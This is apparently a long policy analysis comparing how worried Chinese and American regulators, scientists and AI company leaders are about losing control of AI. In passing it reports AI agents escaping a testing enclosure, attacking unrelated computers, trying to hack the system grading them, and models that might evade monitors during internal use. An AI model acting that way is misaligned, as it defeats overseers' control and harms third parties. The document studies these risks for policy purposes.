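Chinese legislators occasionally dissent. In 1992 about a third of NPC deputies declined to support the Three Gorges Dam, and in 1999 an amendment to the Highway Law fell one vote short in the Standing Committee. These cases are famous because they are rare. Officials usually settle disagreements before a vote, while ministries and Party bodies are still bargaining over the text, and the public seldom learns who objected to what.

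Suppose the NPC passes an AI law in 2028 by 2,900 votes to 3. That would be good evidence that the Party leadership had settled on the text and that almost nobody wanted to oppose it openly. It would be very little evidence of how many deputies thought the law too weak, because a deputy who expected to lose had little to gain from voting against it. In the US House, a member of the minority can build a career on voting against bills that pass.

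The silence is some evidence about policy. If a powerful ministry or a large group of deputies were campaigning in public for emergency limits on AI, outsiders would probably have noticed, so we can say that loss of control has not become a public cause in the NPC. The deputies as a group should get no score. Entering a 0 instead would make China look less worried only because its legislature works differently.

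### China's frameworks and agent guidelines

Chinese regulators have left a much fuller record in three documents. TC260, a technical standards committee guided by CAC, issued the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times, the framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The scenario was vivid, but it was one danger in a long list, so the document gets a 1.

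TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre followed with Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The document added the idea that an AI's intelligence might suddenly leap ahead, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. A new appendix starts with loss of control and recommends a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer cite Hong Yanqing, a Beijing professor who considered the attention to such extreme risks one of the most important changes.

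Version 2.0 of the framework narrowly scores a 3, mainly for its circuit breakers and one-click controls, because an outsider could in principle check whether a developer had installed them. The score is in doubt mainly because the framework still lists loss of control as one of nearly thirty risks and does not make clear how the Party ranks them.

Diplomacy was one reason for publishing these frameworks. TC260 issued both with official English translations, and version 2.0 refers to consensus among governments. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think version 2.0 was primarily for a Chinese audience. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, though it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, and the first version had already led to work on Chinese standards.

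CAC and other agencies then issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026, telling developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. The guidelines are more practical than the frameworks, but they address a milder danger, closer to a malfunction than to an escape. They get a 2 for the principle that users should have the final say. An instruction to "get better" is too vague for a 3, since almost any developer could claim to have complied.

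The score therefore rises in 2025 and falls in 2026, although Chinese policy became more concrete throughout. A researcher who reported only the latest score might wrongly conclude that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had become less worried.

Neither framework is binding. The guidelines have more official weight, but penalties in China normally require a law or regulation. Still, Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials do. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards only four months after the first framework. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale.

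### American testing without a regulator

The nearest American counterpart to CAC's technical bodies is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models and helps write standards, but it cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The removal of "safety" from the name is evidence about the Trump administration's politics, but not about whether the staff stopped examining dangerous behaviour.

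CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and reached new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its director, Chris Fall, said the purpose was to understand frontier AI and its national security implications. That could include loss of control, but it could equally mean only checking whether a model helps terrorists or hackers.

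Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to make the center permanent by writing it into law. Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, the center would also work on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, including the causes of deceptive or unintended behaviour. This is close to what engineers need in order to notice a system working against them.

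On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier version asked for 90 days and that the final order concentrates on cybersecurity. The order binds federal agencies, and a later president could revoke it.

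Trump had postponed the order in May. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped revive it, along with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. David Sacks had led the attempts to stop it. Bessent had therefore already pushed for AI oversight at home, which makes his November speech about keeping human judgment in command a little more credible. But the order focuses on cyberattacks, so we cannot say that he supported it out of fear of losing control of AI.

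Testing before release may also come too late to prevent a loss of control, because a model can escape or disable a monitor while its developer is using it internally. Dave Kasten, an AI policy specialist quoted by Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government learned of it. A review of public releases would be well suited to keeping dangerous tools from criminals, but less useful against a model that misbehaved inside the company.

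Officials completed the detailed framework for these reviews by August 1, and Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump on September 9 to release it and objected to a confidential process. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers look for deception or resistance to shutdown, or only for hacking skills. American federal regulators should therefore have no score for now, rather than a 0, which would treat secrecy as indifference.

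Trump and company executives reached another agreement on September 29. Franzen reports that it emphasises company-run safeguards, outside audits and board oversight, but relies on the companies' promises and creates no statutory regulator. Johnson had called for independent auditors two weeks earlier. The audits in the agreement are voluntary, and nobody can enforce them as the Obernolte-Trahan draft would have allowed.

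### From naming the risk to acting on it

A regulator can name a risk without acting on it, so the fact that CAC's documents describe loss of control while Washington's order is about cybersecurity doesn't show that only CAC takes the danger seriously. The table compares what the main texts cover with what they can compel anyone to do.

| Measure | Who issued it | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
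| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) | TC260, under CAC | AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control | None |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | TC260 and the emergency response centre | A sudden leap in intelligence; shutdown controls | None, though standards may follow |
| Agent guidelines (2026) | CAC and other agencies | "Operational loss of control"; users' final say | Official guidance |
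| CAISI testing agreements | Commerce Department and companies | National security risks | Voluntary |
| Executive order (2026) | President Trump | Mainly cybersecurity | Binds agencies; voluntary for companies |
| SB 53 (2025) | California | Evading control; loss of control that causes injury | Binding, with fines |

Since 2024, Chinese regulators have moved faster on labelling AI-generated content than on loss of control. TC260's first framework covered both subjects, and among the standards planned after it, those on labelling took effect within about a year. Sheehan and Singer write that political control of content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Labelling serves that older Party priority, and it is also much easier to regulate. An inspector can see whether a video has a label, while no laboratory in either country has a fully reliable test for whether a model would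 resist shutdown.

A document can still matter before it is binding. Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese officials went from saying that an AI might one day seek power to telling developers to make sure they can interrupt their agents. American readers who dismiss the frameworks as empty words would have missed that change. But the 2024 document alone would have been a poor basis for predicting it, because its scenario didn't require companies to do anything.

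An agency can also do more about loss of control than its publications suggest. CAISI publishes less about runaway AI than CAC does, yet it has tested unreleased models from leading companies. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. If some of CAISI's tests cover deception or attempts to escape, it may have done more about loss of control than CAC has, but the White House has kept that kind of detail confidential.

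Enforcement after an incident would be stronger evidence than another document. If CAC had ordered Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, to fix the model after it got around the British testing enclosure, that would have shown the agency acting on the danger it describes. The Straits Times, in its September account of China's preparations, mentions the episode but no such order. CAC may have dealt with Moonshot privately, so the lack of a reported order does not prove that it did nothing. The planned standard for grading AI risks will be easier for outsiders to judge, since the final text will show whether a company must prove it can shut a system down before selling it.

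## Scientific advisers

Well-known scientists in both countries have warned that people could lose control of AI, and the most worried of them get the same score on the concern scale. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, argues that senior scientists often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, because academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies while technology executives often dominate the debate in Washington. Leaders can listen to an adviser without agreeing, so the Chinese scientists' worry does not prove that the Chinese state is worried, though some people treat it as proof.

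### What seven Chinese scientists have said

Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, has given some of the starkest warnings. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species" and were "going to be eliminated" if they did nothing (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). He attributed the danger to either the nature of the machines or malicious people, so his warning covers misuse as well as loss of control.

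In July 2026 Yao separated the two, listing misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion as the main risks of frontier AI, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026). *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports that Yao also thinks AGI is arriving faster than expected and lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms.

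Xue Lan studies technology policy rather than building AI. In a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, he sorted AI's risks into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He particularly feared a system that keeps improving itself without human engineers, and said people must avoid that stage. When asked whether a pause could work, he described this danger without answering. He also praised Xi's "vision and foresight". A Chinese adviser can raise an alarming subject more safely if he presents it as a reason to support the leadership.

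Xue would score 2 on the interview alone. He and Yao both score 3 because, in a 2023 paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, they called on major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. An outsider could check whether a company had done that.

Singer and colleagues report that Zeng Yi warned the UN Security Council about possible extinction and signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement asked for no specific action, so it scores a 2. He also co-led a report for the World Internet Conference that proposed a global framework for managing frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The proposal could raise his score to a 3 if it gives particular bodies duties that outsiders can check.

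Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun helped write a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI. Sheehan quotes its argument that a system able to improve itself could set off an intelligence explosion, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan presents the paper as Gao's, while *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* presents it as Huang's, so a researcher who relied on both could easily count it twice.

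Both men have since sounded less alarmed. Gao described AGI as a distant possibility at the 2024 Shanghai conference, where Yao and Zhou Bowen called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Faisal reported that Gao also told a Hong Kong forum that development is "paramount". Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause work on the most powerful models for six months, but two years later he said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. He has also consistently expected AGI in about 2045, which leaves more time to build defences. The academy he chairs has produced little safety research.

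Zhou Bowen proposes that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. In principle, this "45-degree law" would require a slowdown whenever safety fell behind, and Zhou thinks it has. He argued in CAC's official magazine that companies build models first and add safeguards later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026).

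Zhou's own laboratory has done more than most. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 Shanghai conference by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a framework that Concordia and the laboratory wrote together. The framework sets red lines for self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research, and a companion report covers tests of 18 models for signs of crossing them. Zhou still scores 3 rather than 4 because safety research is part of the laboratory's purpose and he is not known to have held back one of its models.

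Zhang Bo said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI, although it was still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to steer, which is closer to the weak sense of *shikong*. He has also used the strong sense, warning that people will lose control of machines that surpass them and that such machines need restrictions. But Zhang thinks intelligence requires some freedom, so an intelligent machine cannot be completely obedient. Xue insists that humans must keep ultimate control, a principle Xi also endorses. If Zhang is right, a fully controllable system would be less capable, so following that principle would mean giving up some capability.

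The table gives each person's main posts and known routes to officials.

| Scientist | Main posts | Route to officials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI | Received a public letter of praise from Xi; met a Politburo member in 2025 | 3 |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Advises the State Council from outside; chaired a science ministry committee on AI | 3 |
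| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Sits on a national AI governance committee | 2 or 3 |
| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory (in 2024) | Led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018 | 2 in 2021, unclear now |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Chairs an AI safety group with members from state security-testing bodies | 3 |
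| Huang Tiejun | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI; professor at Peking University | Chairs a state-backed laboratory | 3 in 2023, 2 in 2025 |
| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI; chief scientist of RealAI | Formerly an expert for a state technology programme | 2 |

These statements were probably not made just to impress foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that most of the remarks it collected from Huang, Zhou and Zhang were in Chinese, often at events with only Chinese audiences. It suggests, however, that some experts may talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted technologists. The paper chose these three because they were among the most vocal, so their views don't show how common such worry is among Chinese scientists.

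### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these scientists helped create China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese experts who attended international safety meetings began to want an institute of their own, and several said so publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month. In July the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. The counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit.

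CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance lists these among its founders:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two bodies under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT);
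- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation.

Tsinghua is at the centre of the association, which uses the university's address and telephone number. CCID is an unusual member because it mainly supports industry and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to balance the safety specialists with an advocate for development.

In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. The association did not test models itself, although several of its members did. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on testing and standards for more than 70 people, including foreign officials. This fits the diplomatic role that Singer and colleagues described a year earlier.

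They think the founders are sincerely worried about catastrophe but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions of AI. A network can represent China abroad without imposing requirements on Chinese developers, and the leadership doesn't have to choose one institution over the others. The name also seems to suit two audiences, since "safety" comes before "development" in the English version and after it in the Chinese.

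An official from the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, confirmed in July 2025 that the association had government support, according to Concordia AI. His job is consistent with putting development first, but an economic planner can also worry about losing control of AI.

CnAISDA is therefore good evidence of what its founders believe but weak evidence of what the government fears. Although it began as a diplomatic tool, it can still change policy at home because it gives people like Yao and Xue more standing with officials.

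### American scientists inside and outside government

Two of the most famous scientists in the American debate work in Canada, Hinton at the University of Toronto and Bengio at the Université de Montréal, according to the signatory list of *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Bengio said in February 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Their warnings influence Americans, but any comparison between the United States and China should list these scientists separately.

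Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, is a better example of a worried US-based scientist. He told Fortune (2026) that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter that Huang signed. The letter's signatories asked specific companies to take a specific action, so Tegmark scores 3.

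Other scientists in the United States disagree sharply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who teaches in Kentucky and puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who teaches in New York and thinks it is effectively zero. Someone who picked only one of them to represent American scientists could conclude that the country is very worried or hardly worried, depending on the choice.

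None of these four holds a formal advisory post under Trump. The main scientific advisory body is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump re-established in January 2025 with David Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs. The first members he named, in March 2026, were mostly technology executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. One of the exceptions was the Nobel-winning physicist John Martinis.

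Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, which is better evidence of his view of the company than of his view of the danger. In September of that year, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. That is a view about who should govern AI, so it gets no score.

At a UN meeting on AI governance in the summer of 2026, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Brookings. The meeting was a clear occasion to discuss loss of control. Her speech scores 0 if she never mentioned the subject, but we can't tell that from a summary of what she emphasised. We can say that the administration chose to send a message about growth.

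Independent scientists do reach some American politicians. On April 30, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting at the Capitol where Xue, Zeng, Tegmark and David Krueger, who works in Montreal, called uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026), in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill*. Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could collaborate on safety technology and monitor shared risks. But Sanders sat with the minority party and could not commit the government to any of this.

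Anthropic's Mythos model may have influenced Trump's officials more than any professor has. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says the model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, seems to have "spooked officials" into opening talks with China. If so, a researcher who studies only scientific advisers will miss one of the main ways technical evidence reaches the White House. But the officials may have been more worried about hackers using a powerful model than about anyone losing control of one.

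### What the surveys can and cannot compare

A survey could show how common worry is, unlike a list of famous names. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and researchers from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, England. Academics made up 66% of the respondents, industry professionals 16% and safety researchers 9%.

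About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Catastrophic risks also include misuse, so two other questions come closer to loss of control. In response to those, 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

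Answers differed widely by profession. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers' average comes from at most about ten people, all of whom had chosen to work on the problem.

Field did not report results by country, but his figures show how easily a false national difference could arise. Suppose an American sample was half safety researchers and half academics, and a Chinese sample was all academics. If each profession answered as Field's respondents did, the American average would be 2.42 and the Chinese average 3.27. The Americans would look much more worried, even though academics in both countries gave the same answers. This is a composition effect, a gap that comes from sampling different kinds of people.

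Field also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. An earlier survey from the same group did separate respondents by country. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading AI conferences, and 352 responded. Those who took their first degree in China gave a median of 28 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 76 years for those who took theirs in the United States.

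That gap is large, but it concerns timing, and a person can expect powerful AI soon without fearing it. The survey also groups people by where they studied, so a researcher who graduated in Beijing and then spent twenty years in California would count as Chinese, even if Chinese officials had never heard of them. It is ten years old and predates ChatGPT.

None of these three surveys samples scientists working in China well enough to compare them with those working in the United States. A useful survey would select people by where they work now, offer the questions in Chinese and English, and report each profession separately. It would also need to protect respondents' anonymity in a way they trust, since a Chinese scientist might hesitate to tell a foreign researcher that the national AI programme was dangerous.

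### Joint statements and the people who sign them

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on statements about extreme risks. An organisation called the Safe AI Forum runs them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the meetings at which scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The first four meetings produced these statements:

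- **Oxford, October 2023:** a call for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled development of frontier AI from creating unacceptable risks.
- **Beijing, March 2024:** a set of red lines that AI development should not cross.
- **Venice, September 2024:** proposals that included global funds for independent safety research and verification, as Fortune (2024) reports.
- **Shanghai, July 2025:** a warning that future systems may deceive people and escape control, with calls for developers to give assurances of safety and for global red lines that others can verify.

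The statements became more urgent over time. Concordia AI notes that the earlier ones mostly described the danger as a future one, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and the former diplomat Fu Ying all signed the Shanghai statement. People with industry ties also signed, including a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun and an American adviser to Elon Musk's xAI.

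These statements are good evidence that influential people in both countries can agree on specific measures, but not of how many others agree, because the signatories selected themselves. A scientist who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy has little reason to spend several days discussing it, and one who attends but disagrees can decline to sign. Nobody publishes a list of those who refused. Yao signed all four statements, which shows that his view is steady, but a count of worried scientists should include him only once.

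People connected with the dialogues don't all think alike, either. Fu leads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which published an article on its website that treats American talk of "existential risks" as strategic positioning. According to the article, such language presents American technology giants as essential partners in controlling the danger. A person can believe in the danger and still suspect the motives of foreigners who talk about it.

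### From worried scientists to a worried state

MIRI included the fears of Yao, Xue and Zeng in its memo on promising signals from China. Readers of such lists may be tempted to infer that China's leaders are worried too, on the assumption that the leaders listen to these scientists. There is some good evidence for that assumption.

Scientists have briefed the Politburo, the Party's group of 24 top officials, on AI at least twice. Gao did so in 2018 and Zheng Nanning, a former university president, in April 2025. What Zheng told the Politburo is not public, but three months later he warned in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI. In July 2025, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, a Politburo member who runs the Party in Shanghai, but the official account does not list the risks they discussed.

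The wording of official documents is a stronger clue. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and again in July 2026. This suggests that the committee's scholars influenced Xi, although someone else may have given him the phrase.

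Zhou's position lets him work with people who can help turn scientists' concerns into technical requirements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that his AI safety group has vice-chairs from the national computer emergency response centre, CAICT, a police research institute and a state body that tests information security. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks.

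There is also strong evidence that growth comes first. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat a Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Singer and colleagues recount that DeepSeek's chief executive was invited to meet Xi soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. Zhou's complaint in the regulator's magazine is mixed evidence, since the CAC gave him a platform but he used it to argue that China still treated safety as an afterthought.

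Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on researchers' visit to the Shanghai conference, concludes that Chinese regulators remain focused mainly on information security and political content, and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain traction. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026), also reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Asia Society's judgement may already be too strong, because in September Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that the AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks, and two weeks later it covered a third version of the national safety framework.

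Scientists and leaders may also mean different things by the same words, so Xi could have picked up Xue's phrase without sharing the fear behind it. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of Xi's July speech, notes it is unclear whether China's leaders share the safety community's worry about AI with goals of its own. An essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech suggested a wider idea of human control that included preserving human judgment and power.

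Gao and Huang's worry about AGI was a poor guide to Chinese policy in 2021, even though Gao had already briefed the Politburo. They wrote that year that catastrophe was the default result of uncontrolled AGI, but the state's next AI regulations covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and Sheehan found that concerns about extreme risks stayed on the margins of policy. Loss of control has since become much more prominent in official texts, so the scientists may have been early rather than ignored.

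Scientists' worries do not prove that their government is worried, in either China or the United States. Russell and Tegmark are as worried as Yao, and American politicians have heard them out, but in September 2026 Trump was calling the warnings a conspiracy.

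## Frontier companies

Unlike Stuart Russell or Andrew Yao, the head of an AI company can hold back a dangerous model without first persuading a politician. In 2026 several heads of American AI companies called for slower development. Most of their Chinese counterparts said little in public about losing control of AI, although some of their companies had begun testing for that risk by the end of the year.

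### What American company heads want

In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

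He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that everyone complies.

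Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Unlike the government's pre-release reviewers, the evaluators would see models still in training or internal use. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent the time on safety research, but he does not want training to stop.

Amodei scores 3 on the concern scale because an outsider can check whether the promised evaluators have arrived and what they can see. The promise would count towards a 4 once Anthropic had given something up to keep it, for example by delaying a model because an evaluator objected.

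OpenAI has a stronger claim to a 4. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Semafor reports more narrowly that OpenAI stopped training the model involved. Even that narrower pause delayed the company's work, and OpenAI made it because agents had escaped its control, so it just reaches a 4. Someone who thinks any company would stop work after such an accident could fairly give it a 3.

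Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call the day he published it (Murphy 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, gets a 3 for supporting a plan with specific steps. He also signed the 2023 pause letter but founded xAI that same year, so his support for a slowdown has not kept him from competing to develop AI.

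Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London, was not among the three. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that he, Amodei and Altman roughly agreed on regulation. It also quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote that everyone at the frontier wanted third parties to test AI systems. Such tests could be meant to guard against hackers and terrorists as much as runaway AI, so on this evidence Hassabis gets a 2.

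Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed openly. In July he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and said he was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) explains that he wants to put "personal superintelligence" in many hands to guard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. His worry is about which people control AI. He scores 0 because he had a clear occasion to discuss whether people could control it at all, and he treated the warnings as excessive.

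### What their staff say

On July 28, a group of 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the tools available in case slowing down became necessary. A person could therefore sign without thinking that the research should be slowed yet.

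Some signers went much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Deseret News (2026) quotes Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, who wrote that nobody yet knew how to keep such systems under human control and called building them "insane and suicidal". But another signer, Thomas Neil James Shadwell of OpenAI, wrote about the time defenders would need to prepare, which sounds more like a worry about cyberattacks. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how many people fear losing control of AI.

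The signers selected themselves, as did the scientists behind the joint statements. Some were executives, including Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and Pachocki, so a researcher should not count them again as staff.

Signing was riskier for some people than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their employees were agreeing with their employers. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed although Zuckerberg publicly disagreed with calls to slow down, so his signature is better evidence of personal conviction than most of the others. Altman did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, but he said on the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

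In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not explained what people should do about the danger. That is a fair criticism of his warning as policy guidance, but it matters less for measuring his concern, because he gave up his job, which is enough for a 4.

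Resignations can also mislead anyone who tracks how worried a company's staff are over time. When the most worried researchers leave, the average level of worry falls even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, a survey of Anthropic's staff taken after September would leave out Coxon.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. The company was preparing to go public and claimed that it could eventually serve a market worth $30 trillion. Limiting the pace of progress would help the leader stay ahead. Karpf's main objection, which holds even if Amodei is sincere, is that a company with so much at stake should not be trusted to police itself.

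Amodei's essay gives the critics some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. He also asks Washington to stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, or training new models on their answers. Stopping this would protect Anthropic's sales whether or not AI ever escaped human control.

But commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position. If the aim were to keep the companies in their current order, those trailing Anthropic should have objected. Zuckerberg did, but Altman and Musk backed the proposal. They may have hoped for rules that would hurt Chinese rivals or smaller developers more, although Amodei's first step would also put outsiders inside OpenAI and xAI, where they could report embarrassing incidents. Self-interest explains the requests about China better than it explains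 that step.

Commercial motive explains Coxon's resignation even less well. It is also no evidence of whether the danger is real, since Amodei has a commercial reason to play the danger up and Zuckerberg has one to play it down.

In China much of the anger was about Amodei's motives. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) reports that Chinese analysts often explain American warnings by balance sheets and polls, and struggle to believe how sincerely some Americans hold their views. Zhang describes a Chinese industry insider who was baffled that Amodei's support for export controls could come simply from his belief in democracy. The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark therefore had a ready audience among Chinese engineers, some of whom were angry at Anthropic for reasons unrelated to runaway AI.

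### What Chinese company leaders say

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), is the clearest exception to Chinese companies' silence. In July he told employees that Zhipu would concentrate for two years on long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, "complete self-training" and safety. *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move 'three mountains'"), from the Chinese technology blog 字母榜, explains the plan. In complete self-training, an AI would write code, prepare its own data, start a training run and use the results to design the next one. People would set the goal but no longer supervise each stage.

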